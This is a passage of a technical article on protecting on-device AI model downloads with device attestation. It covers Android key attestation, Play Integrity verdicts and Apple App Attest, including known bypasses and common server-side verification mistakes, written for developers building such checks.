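| verifiedBootKey | Not zero | 5d08…b1f6 | **0000…0000** |
| osPatchLevel | 202607 or later | 202609 | 202611 |
| Origin and purpose | Generated; sign | Generated; sign | Generated; sign |
| Package name | com.example.notes | com.example.notes | com.example.notes |
| Signing digest | a1e7…4c29 | a1e7…4c29 | a1e7…4c29 |
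| **Decision** | | **Release the model key** | **Refuse: bootloader unlocked** |

The server refuses phone B because its secure hardware correctly reports an unlocked bootloader. Phone B still has better secure hardware and a newer security update than phone A, and its certificates are genuine. The app's name and digest also match, but the server can't rely on them when the bootloader is unlocked.

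The owner of phone B can't change "false" to "true" without invalidating the signature. But these checks don't establish that the phone that made the attestation is the one asking for the model. Le Guevel got past the demonstration server by relaying the challenge to a second, healthy phone, which answered it.

### TEE or StrongBox

The developer in this example accepts both kinds of secure hardware, but could have required StrongBox. A TEE shares the main processor with Android, and researchers have repeatedly broken into TEEs. Le Guevel cites one team that extracted keys from the TEE on Qualcomm chips by observing side effects of the processor's work, and another that broke the protection of keys on Samsung phones. *Break the Trust Chain of the Ethereum Phone*, by hhj4ck, describes an attack that starts from a flaw in the first code a MediaTek chip runs, gains full control of a phone called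 the dGEN1, and extracts private keys that the phone's maker said would never leave the TEE. The dGEN1 needed custom software for its cryptocurrency keys, so this attack is better evidence about that phone than about TEEs in general.

Google has stricter requirements for StrongBox. Manufacturers must have the chip certified against a recognised standard for secure chips, or have an accredited laboratory test it against highly capable attackers. StrongBox can still have flaws. InfoconDB's *Google Reimagined a Phone* describes how Google's own security testers broke into the Titan M2, the Pixel 6's security chip, before the phone went on sale. In April, heise online's *Patchday* (2026) reported a StrongBox flaw that Google rated "high" and that affected components from NXP and Thales, among others. It was unclear what an attacker could do with the flaw.

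Requiring StrongBox improves a model gate less than these comparisons suggest. StrongBox protects the attested key but not the model, which still runs in ordinary memory. It also doesn't make the reported boot state more reliable if the bootloader is compromised. The Pixel 6 testers bypassed key attestation through the bootloader, without needing a flaw in the security chip.

A thief can choose the phone with the weakest TEE on the market and extract its attestation key. Requiring StrongBox could help against this, but checking the two security levels isn't enough, because anyone with the stolen key can sign a new certificate that lists StrongBox. On recent phones, the provisioning information extension provides a better check. Google can include an entry there that identifies the secure hardware as a TEE or StrongBox, based on a signature from the chip's manufacturer, and the thief can't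 rewrite the certificate that contains it. Where this entry exists, a server that requires StrongBox should compare it with the security levels.

The requirement excludes every phone without a separate security chip, even if its manufacturer maintains it well. These chips add to a phone's cost, so cheaper models are probably the most likely to lack one. *No Two Biometrics (APIs) Are Alike* (Gerlei and Vergara Lecue, 2026) points developers to the Android Device Security Database, a research project that lists some of the phones with StrongBox. TEEs, by contrast, are available across Android. Android Developers' *Implement hardware-backed attestation for digital credentials* lets issuers of digital identity documents set a minimum security level, but doesn't require them to.

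Most model developers should probably accept a TEE as well as StrongBox. Requiring StrongBox makes more sense when the model is unusually valuable and runs only on expensive recent phones, since few customers would then lose access.

### Breaking Chains

All of this depends on the server's code being correct. At the 2025 Black Hat security conference, Alex Gonzalez, a security tester at Amazon, presented flaws in how servers check Android attestations. The research began with a service that used attestation to keep out bots. Gonzalez found several ways around its checks and traced some of the problems to Google's open-source library for reading attestation chains.

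According to Conference Intel's *Breaking Chains* (2025), a summary of the talk, an attacker could keep a key in ordinary memory and have the server accept it as hardware-backed. The summary calls this a "certificate extension attack", which probably means adding a certificate to the end of a genuine chain. The industry had relied on the library since 2016, and for years the problem had no CVE, the public identifier security teams use to track a flaw, so developers who used the library could easily have missed it.

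After one service fixed the library, bots fell from 30% of its traffic to 2%, which suggests that bot operators were already using the flaw. The summary omits the period and how the service counted bots, and some operators may have found less visible methods. A 93% reduction is a success in fraud control, but if a model gate had the same flaw, anyone who knew of it could have obtained the model key with a laptop and one healthy phone.

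The documentation for this older Java library described it as "meant for production use". Google has since deprecated it, according to the Android Open Source Project's *Android Key Attestation Library*, and now recommends a newer library written in Kotlin. Google says the new library is well tested and handles unusual cases that developers' own code often misses.

### Other ways to get the check wrong

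Even with a better library, a developer can leave out part of the check. The Kotlin library needs a set of trusted roots, a list of revoked certificates and the current time. The sample code in the Android Open Source Project's *Android Key Attestation Verifier* passes it an empty list of revoked certificates, and the first example doesn't check the challenge. These omissions are reasonable in a short demonstration, but a release server with both of them will accept revoked attestation keys and replayed attestations. The library also returns the boot state and security level as part of a successful result, so the developer's code still has to compare those values with its requirements before releasing the model.

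General-purpose certificate software causes a different problem. Duo's *Chain of Fools* reports that its researchers, while building a prototype, found no obvious safe way to check an Android attestation with a common Python module. Much of the online advice was to load the intermediate certificates, the ones between the leaf and the root, as trusted roots. But the phone supplies those certificates, so an attacker can send a chain that ends in their own root, and a server that follows this advice will accept it.

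Checking code can also be too strict. A-SIT Plus warns that some Android phones encode the extension incorrectly. *@peculiar/asn1-android*, a JavaScript library that reads these extensions, documents a case where the entries in the two lists are out of order and provides a separate, more tolerant parser for such phones. Accepting entries in the wrong order is fairly harmless because the signature still covers them, but skipping an entry that the parser can't read is dangerous if that entry is the boot state.

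### The 2026 root change

In 2026, correctly written servers began rejecting healthy phones because Google had changed the root certificate. The old root used the RSA signature algorithm, and the new one uses ECDSA, a more compact algorithm, on the P-384 elliptic curve. Google told developers to add the new root by January, and phones with RKP began receiving certificates under it in February. From 10 April, those phones used only the new root.

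Bayton's *What is the key attestation root certificate change in 2026?* explains that after the change, a server that trusts only the old root would reject every phone with RKP, which includes most modern Android phones. Phones with keys from the factory can't switch and will use the old root for as long as they last. A server therefore needs to trust both roots, because one that trusts only the new root would reject these older phones.

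For some servers, adding the root was not enough. *Android Key Attestation Root Certificate Rotation (2026)*, from the security company Protectt.ai, lists servers that could check only RSA signatures and others that expected a chain of a fixed length. The company also points out that when a gate's server can't validate a chain, that doesn't show that anyone tampered with the phone. If "unknown root" errors jump from almost none to half of all requests overnight, the developer should check the server before suspecting customers of tampering.

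Protectt.ai recommends that a server load its roots from Google's web address and refresh them, so that nobody forgets the next change. Google, however, tells developers not to fetch trusted roots while the server is running, and to handle changes through a formal process. Google's advice is safer for a model gate, because an attacker who interfered with even one automatic download could add their own root and sign any attestations they liked. A program can still watch the address and alert a person when the list changes.

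Google has issued several certificates for its old RSA root key, and the first expired on 24 May 2026. Older phones may still send that certificate, and a server that requires an unexpired root certificate could reject them, even though the key is still valid and Google's current certificate for it lasts until 2042. The server can avoid this by comparing the root's public key with Google's, as Google's instructions suggest.

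### What the signatures assume

Whichever root a phone uses, the scheme is secure only if nobody can work out a private key from the matching public key. Working out the private key would mean finding the prime factors of a very large number for RSA, or computing a discrete logarithm on an elliptic curve for ECDSA.

ECDSA also depends on good random numbers. To sign a message whose hash is z, the phone picks a secret number k, derives a value r from it, and computes

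s = (z + r·d) / k

where d is the private key and the arithmetic is modulo a large prime number that belongs to the curve. The signature is the pair (r, s). If the phone ever uses the same k for two messages, r is the same in both signatures, and anyone who has them can calculate

k = (z₁ − z₂) / (s₁ − s₂)  and then  d = (s₁·k − z₁) / r

If a phone's random-number generator is faulty, two attestations could be enough for the owner of any server that receives them to calculate the phone's attestation key. *DroidCCT* (2026) describes a system that collects billions of samples from the cryptographic components of Android phones and tests them for flaws of this general kind, including poor random numbers, weak keys and signs that the time a calculation takes reveals a secret.

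A sufficiently large quantum computer would break RSA and ECDSA even on phones with no flaws. Revocation wouldn't help, because an attacker could calculate the private key of Google's root and issue new certificates. But a forged attestation is useful only while some server still trusts the broken algorithm, unlike encrypted data, which an attacker can record today and decrypt years later. Google therefore has until such a computer exists to replace the signatures, though the root change showed that old phones can't always make such a switch.

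Android has started moving to quantum-resistant signatures but hasn't finished. Privacy Guides' *Android 17 is Getting a Post Quantum Cryptography Upgrade* (2026) reports Google's March 2026 announcement that Android 17 would support ML-DSA, a signature algorithm designed to withstand quantum computers. Apps can use ML-DSA keys in secure hardware, and version 500 of the attestation extension can describe them. Google is also adding the algorithm to Verified Boot and has started adapting KeyMint's certificate chains.

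The two roots that Google tells servers to trust use RSA and ECDSA, and Google says an ML-DSA root is planned. A phone can already have an ML-DSA key whose attestation ends in an ECDSA signature. Somebody who could forge ECDSA signatures could write a certificate for their own key instead of attacking the phone's ML-DSA key, so asking for ML-DSA keys doesn't yet protect a release server from quantum computers. The server does need to be ready for another root, which some phones already in use will probably never support.

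## Using Play Integrity verdicts

A developer who doesn't want to maintain certificate-checking code can use Play Integrity and let Google collect and judge the evidence. Google looks at the phone, the app and the user's Google Play account. Google reports more than 20 billion of these checks a day.

The release server has much less work to do, but it also receives much less information. It gets signed conclusions such as MEETS_DEVICE_INTEGRITY, without the certificate chain, boot key or patch date behind them, and it can't trace the signature to a public root. BMI notes that a server that verifies a verdict itself uses a key from the Google Play Console, the website where developers manage their apps. The server trusts that key because the developer downloaded it securely from Google.

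### From the app to the release server

Play Integrity offers two kinds of request, standard and classic. Google's *Make a standard API request* gives the steps for the standard kind. For a model download, they would go like this:

1. When the app starts, it prepares for later requests by letting Google Play store some of the evidence on the phone. This takes a few seconds.
2. The app asks the release server for a model, and the server sends back a challenge.
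3. The app writes out its full request, including the model's name and version and the challenge, and computes a hash of it.
4. The app passes the hash to Play Integrity in a field called requestHash. It gets back an integrity token, which is a signed and encrypted package containing the verdicts and the hash.
5. The app sends the request and the token to the release server, which forwards the token to Google. Google decrypts and verifies it and returns the contents as plain text.
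6. The release server computes the hash of the request itself. If the result matches the hash in the token, the server reads the verdicts and decides whether to release the model key.

The hash ties the token to one download. Suppose a developer gives a small model to everyone and a large one only to subscribers, and checks the phone in both cases. Without the hash, an attacker could obtain a token while asking for the small model and attach it to a request for the large one. The hash prevents this because any change to the request makes the comparison in step 6 fail.

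Google also limits the reuse of tokens. If a server repeatedly asks Google to decrypt the same token, the device verdict is empty and the app and licensing verdicts are UNEVALUATED. But Google promises only to stop a token from being reused "many times", so the release server should still accept each challenge only once.

A classic request works similarly, with a field called nonce in place of requestHash. According to Google's *Make a classic API request*, Google recomputes every verdict for a classic request, whereas it may rely on stored evidence for a standard one. Classic requests take a few seconds instead of a few hundred milliseconds, and Google recommends them only for occasional, valuable actions. Downloading a model qualifies, since a phone does it only a few times a year, and a few extra seconds add little to a download of several gigabytes.

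By default, an app can make 10,000 Play Integrity requests a day across all its users. At one request per phone, sending a new model to 5 million phones would take 500 days. Developers who publish on Google Play can ask for a higher limit. Google also warns against making classic requests from many devices at the same time, which is another reason to release a new model in stages.

### The app and licensing verdicts

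Once the hash matches, Google recommends checking the app and the user's licence before the device. Google's *Integrity verdicts* defines three values for the app:

- **PLAY_RECOGNIZED** means that the app and its signing certificate match a version that Google Play distributes.
- **UNRECOGNIZED_VERSION** means that the package name or certificate doesn't match Google's records.
- **UNEVALUATED** means that Google didn't assess the app, for example because it didn't trust the phone enough.

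A release server should accept only PLAY_RECOGNIZED. It should also check that the package name in the app integrity part of the verdict matches its own app's, because an attacker can publish a different app on Google Play and get PLAY_RECOGNIZED for it. The token's request details also include the package name, but Google warns that someone could have altered that copy in transit.

The licensing verdict is LICENSED if the user installed or updated the app from Google Play, UNLICENSED if not, and UNEVALUATED if Google couldn't tell. An honest user can get UNEVALUATED because they aren't signed in to Google Play. Requiring LICENSED keeps out copies of the app from other sources, but a thief can get a licence for a free app by installing it from Google Play.

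Both checks cause trouble for developers who distribute their apps outside Google Play, because copies installed that way get UNRECOGNIZED_VERSION and UNLICENSED (MacDonald and Herwig, 2026, *AttestLens*). Android Enterprise warned that Google might not recognise even the official copy of a company's management app as having come from Google Play if the company set up the phone by scanning a QR code. Google later changed its policy for verified management apps, but a developer whose AI app comes preinstalled should test for this problem before enforcing the checks.

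### Basic, device and strong

The device verdict lists every label the phone qualifies for, but by default it can contain only MEETS_DEVICE_INTEGRITY. Developers have to opt in to the basic and strong labels, and on Android 13 or later Google returns those two only to copies of the app that Google Play installed or updated.

The meaning of each label depends on the version of Android:

| Label | Android 13 or later | Android 12 or earlier |
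|---|---|---|
| MEETS_BASIC_INTEGRITY | The phone has a key attestation that leads to Google's root. The bootloader may be unlocked. | The phone passes basic checks of its system. The bootloader may be unlocked. |
| MEETS_DEVICE_INTEGRITY | Hardware-backed evidence shows a locked bootloader and a certified manufacturer's version of Android. | The phone appears genuine and certified. Google uses hardware evidence if it is available and software evidence if not. |
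| MEETS_STRONG_INTEGRITY | The phone meets the device label's conditions, and every part of its system has had a security update in the past year. | Hardware-backed evidence shows that the phone started approved software. The last update can be any age. |

The basic label is no use for a model gate because a rooted phone can receive it. A server that checks only that the list of labels is not empty will release the model to phones it should refuse.

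The strong label causes subtler mistakes. For example, two phones might request a model in December 2026, both with locked bootloaders and the software their manufacturers installed.

| | Phone C | Phone D |
|---|---|---|
| Android version | 12 | 14 |
| Last security update | March 2023 | August 2025 |
| Labels | Basic, device, strong | Basic, device |
| **Server's rule** | | |
| Strong label, any version | Release | Refuse |
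| Strong label and Android 13 or later | Refuse | Refuse |
| Strong label up to Android 12, device label from 13 | Release | Release |
| Device label and Android 13 or later | Refuse | Release |

A server that checks only for the strong label releases the model to phone C, which has gone almost four years without an update and probably has many published flaws, but refuses phone D, which is only 16 months behind. To avoid this, the developer can opt in to the deviceAttributes field, which contains the Android version as a number (33 for Android 13).

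Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* suggests the third rule to developers who want the strong label to keep its old meaning. According to Microsoft (2025), its service for managing employees' phones, Intune, followed this advice when the definition changed and was due to enforce the new definition by 30 September 2025.

For most model gates, the fourth rule is a better starting point, because it requires hardware evidence from every phone and doesn't refuse phones only because their updates are late. The second rule makes sense for a more valuable model, if the developer can tolerate turning away more honest owners. Google estimated that the update requirement would reduce strong verdicts on Android 13 or later by about 14.5%, although the figure varies between apps.

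Excluding Android 12 and earlier also removes an incentive to cheat. If a server accepted those versions, a newer phone that passed itself off as an older one would face the weaker rules in the right-hand column of the labels table. Google says the version field is most reliable on Android 13 or later, so the server would apply the weaker rules to the phones where that field is least reliable.

### The contest over software signals

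Google's earlier service, SafetyNet, shows why hardware evidence matters. According to MacDonald and Herwig, Google introduced its attestation feature in 2017, deprecated it in June 2022 and shut it down in January 2025. The feature gave developers two results, basicIntegrity and ctsProfileMatch. The first was meant to catch rooted phones and emulators, which are programs that imitate a phone on a computer. The second was also meant to catch unlocked bootloaders and uncertified devices.

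Much of the evidence came from software running on the phone. In *DroidGuard*, Thomas reverse-engineered the component that collected it. Some checks were simple, such as looking in four standard places for "su", a program that gives other programs root access. For the harder checks, Google sent the phone a new program for every attestation, written for a virtual machine (a simulated processor) that only Google's component contained. Each update shuffled the virtual machine's internal layout to keep attackers from reusing earlier work.

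This made the checks slow to analyse but didn't make them secure. Thomas worked out 66 of the machine's 98 operations and found that only five mattered for getting past basicIntegrity. Google's servers decided and signed the result, so an attacker couldn't forge it. But the decision depended on what the phone reported, and someone with root access could change that.

Owners of rooted phones passed Google's checks in two main ways. Tools such as Magisk, which is widely used for rooting, could hide the files and settings that Google checked for. Other tools changed the phone's build fingerprint, a line of text that identifies its model and Android version. If a rooted phone presented the fingerprint of an older certified model without hardware attestation, Google had no reason to expect hardware evidence and could fall back on software checks, which were then easy to satisfy.

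In *On the (In)Security of Manufacturer-provided Remote Attestation Frameworks in Android*, presented at the 2023 ESORICS security conference, Zhou, Xiao and colleagues showed that this weakness affected both SafetyNet and a similar Huawei service, SafetyDetect. Both services used hardware evidence when a phone supplied it and accepted software evidence when it didn't. An attacker could therefore use a downgrade attack to make a phone with good secure hardware look like one that had none.

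In their attack, the app on a compromised phone requested an attestation and got a bad result, which the researchers' code replaced with a good one before the app could forward it. The good result came from a "trusted device" that the researchers controlled. For Huawei's service, this device was a script on a laptop. Google's constantly changing program had to run on a real copy of Android, so the researchers prepared a OnePlus 5T that hid all signs of modification. In both cases, the company's server signed the good result.

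Zhou and colleagues tested the attack on ten rooted phones running Android 5 to 11. SafetyNet failed to run on five of them, which left 15 combinations of phone and service. The attack worked on all 15, while two popular hiding tools each worked on nine. They then searched 35,245 popular apps, found 104 that used one of the services, and bypassed the check in all of them, including Pokémon GO and Huawei Wallet.

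None of the 104 apps required hardware evidence. An example in Thomas's paper shows that SafetyNet's response listed the kinds of evidence Google had used, so developers could have checked for hardware evidence. Zhou and colleagues suppose that developers didn't want to exclude older phones. Developers who gate a model face the same temptation to accept weaker evidence, but anyone who can imitate an old phone can use a fallback meant for a few old phones.

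### What the 2025 change closed

Google closed this route on phones running Android 13 or later by requiring hardware-backed evidence for verdicts. *Making the Play Integrity API faster, more resilient, and more private* (Elliott, 2024) announced the change in December 2024. Developers could switch immediately, and Google moved the rest in May 2025.

A user can no longer get the device label on those phones by hiding root files or changing the fingerprint, because neither changes what the secure hardware signs. Few honest owners lost the label, because Google already used hardware evidence on most of these phones. Google expected the share of device verdicts to fall by only about 0.4%.

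The verdicts still have gaps. Phones with Android 12 or earlier can get the device label from software evidence. An attacker can also forge the hardware evidence with a leaked attestation key, or relay a genuine token from an uncompromised phone, much as Zhou and colleagues swapped one result for another.

As an exception, Google can "fallback to other signals" and issue a temporary device verdict when hardware evidence is unavailable, but it doesn't explain this in detail. The fallback presumably keeps apps working if an attestation system fails or Google has to revoke the keys of many legitimate phones at once. Unlike SafetyNet's response, Play Integrity's documented fields don't list the kinds of evidence used, so a release server can't distinguish a temporary verdict from an ordinary one.

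The change may also have made it harder to detect that a locked phone has been rooted through a flaw in Android. Any sign of that has to come from the other signals Google collects, and Google now collects about 90% fewer signals for its default verdict, which makes the check faster and more private. Google hasn't published which signals it dropped, so outsiders can't tell how much this matters.

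### Google's 80% figure

Elliott reported that apps using Play Integrity features had "80% less unauthorized usage on average compared to other apps". Google (2025) was slightly more specific a few weeks later, describing the 80% as a reduction in usage from "unverified and untrusted sources". That post also discusses Google Play's automatic protection, which adds a check that the app came from Google Play, so the figure may cover more than the verdicts described here.

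Google didn't publish how it calculated the 80% figure. The figure comes from comparing apps that use these features with apps that don't, and the two groups differ in other ways. MacDonald and Herwig examined 125,421 Android apps and found that about 90% contained neither SafetyNet nor Play Integrity. Use of Play Integrity was highest among the most popular apps. Of the apps whose code called it, 94% also had some other protection, such as their own checks for rooting. Those protections, or the larger security budgets of companies with popular apps, could account for some of the 80%.

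The figure measures unauthorised usage, which includes people running pirated copies of a game. Reducing that is valuable to the game's developer, but the figure doesn't measure model theft or how often a determined attacker gets a good verdict on a phone that should fail. Even if Play Integrity made model extraction 80% less likely on every phone, the expected number of thefts in the earlier example of 5 million phones would fall from five a year to one, and the chance of at least one theft in a year would still be 63%.

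### Choosing between Play Integrity and key attestation

Google's *Stronger threat detection, simpler integration* recommends Play Integrity over direct key attestation for most developers. Google handles differences between phones, problems with attestation keys and changes of root certificate, so developers who used Play Integrity didn't have to do anything when the root changed in 2026. Google can also change a phone's verdict when it detects excessive activity or a compromised key.

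Play Integrity has some optional signals that key attestation lacks. Recent device activity shows roughly how many tokens an app has requested on a phone in the past hour, which can expose a phone that is producing evidence for many others, but not a thief who needs only one token. Device recall, still in beta, lets a developer store three yes-or-no values about a phone that survive a factory reset. A developer could use one to mark phones that have already received the model.

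A developer who relies on Play Integrity gives up control to Google, which decides what each label means and can change it, as it did in 2025. The strong label requires a security update from within the past year. Developers who verify attestations on their own server can set a different limit, such as three months or three years, and can also admit alternative operating systems. Relying on Play Integrity also means that an outage at Google can stop every new download.

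For a model gate, the most important difference from key attestation is that a Play Integrity verdict doesn't supply a key. Key attestation lets the release server encrypt the model key to the attested key, so only the phone's secure hardware can decrypt it. With Play Integrity, the app can make its own key pair and include the public key in the hashed request. This shows that the public key was part of the request Google assessed, but it doesn't prove that the private key is in secure hardware.

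Using both systems solves this if the server links them. The app should include the attested public key and the server's challenge in the request it hashes for Play Integrity. Otherwise an attacker could combine a good verdict from one phone with a key attestation from another.

Combining Play Integrity with key attestation gives less protection than two independent checks would, because on Android 13 or later Play Integrity itself relies on key attestation. An attacker who gets past the release server with a leaked attestation key may well get past Google too. Adding Play Integrity helps most with other problems, such as a mistake in the server's own checking code or an app that Google doesn't recognise, but it also adds another check that honest device owners can fail.

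A small developer with a modest model should probably use Play Integrity alone, with classic requests and the fourth rule from the table. This takes far less work than direct key attestation, and a correct Play Integrity setup is safer than a flawed certificate check. If the model is valuable enough to justify encrypting its key for each phone, the developer should rely mainly on direct key attestation and also require Play Integrity where Google Play is available. An app that has to run without Google Play needs key attestation regardless of the model's value.

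## Checking an Apple App Attest attestation

A developer who ships the same model on iPhones needs App Attest, because Android key attestation and Play Integrity don't work there. The release server checks Apple's attestation of the app's key once and stores the public key. It then uses that public key to check the assertions that the app signs later.

### Attesting the key

Apple's *Secure your apps with App Attest* (2026), a developer talk, describes how the first stage works. The app asks for a new key pair. The private key stays in the Secure Enclave, and the app receives a key identifier, a hash of the public key. The app then gets a challenge from the release server and asks Apple to attest the key. The phone collects data from the Secure Enclave, including a snapshot of the hardware's properties at startup, and sends it to Apple. If Apple accepts the data, the app receives an attestation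 and forwards it to the release server.

The release server has to check the attestation itself. Apple has no service that does this for developers, an Apple engineer confirms in *App Attest Validation & Request*, a thread on Apple's developer forum.

Attesting a key can be slow. One developer on Apple's *App Attest & DeviceCheck* forum reported waits of seven to eight seconds, and Apple recommends doing it in the background. *Establishing app integrity*, a German guideline for digital identity wallets, warns that Apple may slow down apps that request more than 100 attestations a second. At that rate, attesting 5 million phones would take about 14 hours. But each installation needs only one attestation, so most phones will have one long before the developer releases a new model.

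A few phones never get an attestation. In September 2026, the developer of an app with about 360,000 active users reported on Apple's forum that attestation had failed for about 30 of them with an "invalid key" error. On several phones it kept failing for weeks, even with newly made keys. At that rate, attestation would fail on about 400 of 5 million phones. The server still shouldn't release the model just because an app reports that App Attest is unavailable, since a modified app can send the same report.

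### What the server checks

An attestation contains a certificate chain, a receipt for Apple's fraud metric, and authenticator data, which describes the app and the key. Apple tells developers to make these checks:

| Check | Required value | What it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate chain | Ends at Apple's App Attest root | An attestation that Apple didn't sign |
| Nonce | Matches the server's own calculation | A replayed attestation or altered authenticator data |
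| Key identifier | Matches the hash of the attested public key | A key other than the one Apple attested |
| App identifier hash | Matches the hash of the developer's App ID | Another developer's app, or a copy that someone else has signed |
| Counter | 0 | A key that has already signed assertions |
| Environment | "appattest" plus seven zero bytes | A development build |

The calculations use SHA256, a standard hash function with a 32-byte result. The symbol ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end.

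clientDataHash = SHA256(challenge)

nonce = SHA256(authenticatorData ‖ clientDataHash)

key identifier = SHA256(public key)

app identifier hash = SHA256(Team ID + "." + bundle ID)

The Team ID is a ten-character code for the developer's Apple account, and the bundle ID is the app's own name, such as com.example.notes.

Apple signs a leaf certificate that contains the nonce. The server recalculates the nonce from the challenge and all of the authenticator data, so if an attacker replaces the app identifier hash, for example, the result no longer matches the nonce in the certificate. The attacker can't change the certificate's nonce without Apple's private key.

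The app identifier check is essential because Apple may attest a key for an app the developer never made. In the 2021 conference talk *Is Attestation All We Need?*, Lyrchikov reported that an attacker could modify an app, sign it again and still get an attestation. Everything in the attestation would be valid except the app identifier hash, so a server that skipped this check would accept the modified app.

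The server should trust only the App Attest root, not every root Apple operates, according to A-SIT Plus' *iOS DeviceCheck / App Attest Deep Dive*. *Establishing app integrity* notes that Apple offers no way to look up whether it has revoked an App Attest certificate, so there is no counterpart to Google's status list.

Developers who test their code against Apple's published example may get a nonce mismatch. In August 2026, *App Attest Validation Guide sample appears internally inconsistent* reported that the example's nonce matches only if the server joins the challenge itself, not its hash, to the authenticator data. The app supplies the value called clientDataHash, so perhaps whoever made the example forgot to hash the challenge first. The developer who found the mismatch declined to make the server accept both versions, which seems right. An attestation from the developer's own iPhone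 is a better test than the example.

### The fields added in iOS 27

On iOS 27 and later, the authenticator data also contains the app's version number and a launch category, which shows how the app was distributed. The category is 2 for Apple's TestFlight testing service, 3 for development builds, 4 for the App Store, and 5 for company-internal and ad hoc distribution. A release server for a public app should normally accept only 4. The server can also use the version number to refuse old releases with known flaws, as it can on Android.

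Older versions of iOS don't supply these fields, so a server that requires them will exclude every iPhone that hasn't been updated to iOS 27. Most developers won't want that yet, but it could be useful for a very valuable model, because App Attest has no other way to set a minimum version of iOS.

Apple also brought App Attest to Macs with macOS 27. Mac owners can turn off two protections that iPhone owners can't: full security mode, which checks the operating system, and System Integrity Protection, which guards system files. The certificate for a Mac therefore includes the key's access policy, which the server must compare with a fixed value that Apple publishes. In the 2026 talk, Apple describes the Secure Enclave as enforcing these conditions. A developer on Apple's forum has asked whether it enforces System Integrity Protection or whether ordinary software only reads the setting. In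 the second case, an attacker who controls macOS could falsify the setting.

### Signing the request for the model

In the second stage, the app signs an assertion whenever it asks the server for something valuable, such as a model. Anthropic's *App Attest for iOS and macOS apps* describes another use, in which genuine copies of an app call Claude models. Those models stay on Anthropic's servers, so someone who gets past the check can use a model without paying but can't copy its weights.

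For a model download, the release server sends a new challenge. The app writes out its request, called the client data, with the challenge and the model's name and version in it. The Secure Enclave then signs a nonce that covers the whole request:

clientDataHash = SHA256(clientData)

nonce = SHA256(authenticatorData ‖ clientDataHash)

The server recomputes the nonce and checks the signature with the public key from the first stage. It also checks the challenge, the app identifier hash and, on iOS 27, the launch category and version. If an attacker changes the request from a small model to a large one, the nonce changes and the signature check fails.

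Two details can cause errors in the checking code. Most signature libraries hash their input before checking it, so they need the nonce itself, not the two pieces of data from which the server computes it. An iOS 27 developer reported on Apple's forum that their server rejected every assertion, possibly because it passed in those two pieces instead. The developer also noted that the new fields begin where a standard WebAuthn parser would expect information about a key.

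Each assertion includes a counter, which Apple requires to be higher than the last one the server accepted from that key. A replayed assertion fails because its counter is too low. *Establishing app integrity* requires the counter to rise by exactly one, but then an honest user whose connection drops after the app has signed a request would fail on the next attempt, so Apple's rule is better for a model download. BMI's *Mobile Device Vulnerability Management Concept* suggests that a big jump could mean the phone is signing for other devices, so the server should record the jump even if it accepts the request.

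Apple doesn't examine the phone again when the app makes an assertion. Apple states in its 2026 talk that the phone makes assertions locally, although A-SIT Plus writes that they require contact with Apple's servers. If the owner jailbreaks the phone after Apple attests a key, the key can still produce valid signatures. A developer could require a new key and a new attestation for each model, which is practical for something that people download a few times a year. How much this helps depends on whether Apple would refuse to attest a key on a jailbroken phone.

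### No boot state and no patch level

Unlike Android key attestation, App Attest has no field for the phone's boot state or the date of its last security update. It attests a copy of an app on Apple hardware. According to BMI, iOS provides no hardware-backed information about the phone's model, operating system version or patch level. The app can read these details from iOS, but a compromised copy of iOS can return false values.

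Apple may well consider the phone's boot state before it attests a key, since the data it receives includes a snapshot of that state from startup, but it doesn't publish its rules or pass on what it finds. The missing boot state matters less than it would on Android, because iPhone owners can't unlock the bootloader. The missing patch level is a bigger problem, because jailbreaks depend on flaws that Apple fixes in later updates, and the release server has no reliable way to refuse a phone whose owner has deliberately kept an old, vulnerable version of iOS.

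### Modified apps and jailbroken phones

According to Apple's *Assessing fraud risk*, a modified app on an unmodified device "can't create valid assertions", but an attacker who changes the operating system "might bypass restrictions". Apple considers such an attack difficult and unlikely to cause widespread fraud, but a model developer has to worry about even one success.

In the 2026 talk, Apple warned that a compromised device could pass attestation and act as a broker for modified apps on other devices. In *How can a compromised device pass attestations*, Lou asked how that was possible, given that Apple had presented App Attest as assurance that an app was on a secure device. An Apple engineer explained that someone could set up a device to produce attestations from a genuine copy of the app and pass them on. The thread also includes the more direct question of whether jailbreaking can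 compromise App Attest, but the engineer's replies didn't address it.

The most direct claims about jailbroken phones come from people at security companies. Lyrchikov, who worked at Thales, concluded that App Attest could detect neither a jailbroken phone nor an app that an attacker had modified while it was running. That work used an iPhone 8 with iOS 14, and Apple may have improved its checks since. Guardsquare's *Attestation on Android and iOS Is Not as Secure as You Think* (2025) similarly claims that an attacker with a jailbroken phone can change the app's code in memory while its Team ID and bundle ID stay the same, so the attestation still looks right. Guardsquare also claims that a flaw in iOS 14.0 to 17.0 let people install an app with any identifiers, which would defeat the app identifier check on those versions. Guardsquare sells app protection, so it benefits if developers find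 Apple's inadequate.

Sources with less to gain are more cautious but reach similar conclusions. SwiftRocks' *App Attest*, by an iOS developer, stresses that App Attest is not a jailbreak check. BMI found Apple's documentation unclear about whether App Attest might detect a jailbreak, and plans to add separate jailbreak-detection software. *Extending Layered Attestation into ARM Application Run-Times* (2026) notes that both App Attest and Play Integrity measure an app only when it loads.

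A developer should plan as if a jailbroken iPhone could pass attestation, although this evidence doesn't prove that every one does today. The gate's strength on iPhones then depends mostly on how hard they are to jailbreak.

### A second key for decryption

An App Attest key can't decrypt a model key, because Apple's *DCAppAttestService* only lets an app generate a key, have Apple attest it and sign assertions with it. On Android, the release server can encrypt the model key so that only the phone's secure hardware can decrypt it.

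A-SIT Plus describes a workaround called emulated key attestation. The app makes a second key pair in the Secure Enclave, this time one that it can use for decryption, and includes the new public key, K, in the data that it hashes for Apple:

clientDataHash = SHA256(challenge ‖ K)

This fits Apple's *attestKey(_:clientDataHash:completionHandler:)*, which describes the hash as covering a single-use block of data that embeds the server's challenge, so the block can contain other data too. The nonce in Apple's certificate now depends on K, so if an attacker swaps in another key on the way to the server, the nonce won't match. The app can also put K in the client data of an assertion, which allows a new decryption key for each download without another attestation.

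Apple's signature covers K, but not where its private key is stored. The server relies on the genuine app's code to create that key in the Secure Enclave. An attacker who changes the code of the running app on a jailbroken phone can substitute a K generated on a laptop. The request will look identical, so the server will encrypt the model key to the laptop's key. On Android, the phone's secure hardware signs a certificate that includes the key's security level.

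The second key is still worth having because it stops someone who only intercepts the server's reply, or copies the app's files to another device, from decrypting the model key. An attacker who can alter the running app gains fairly little from the weakness, because the same access would probably let them copy the model after the app decrypts it.

### The fraud metric

Apple's one tool for finding a phone that acts as a broker is the fraud metric, an approximate count of the keys Apple has attested for the app on that phone in the past 30 days. To get it, the release server sends Apple the receipt from an attestation, and Apple returns a new receipt that includes the metric. Apple tells developers to expect a low number but doesn't say how low.

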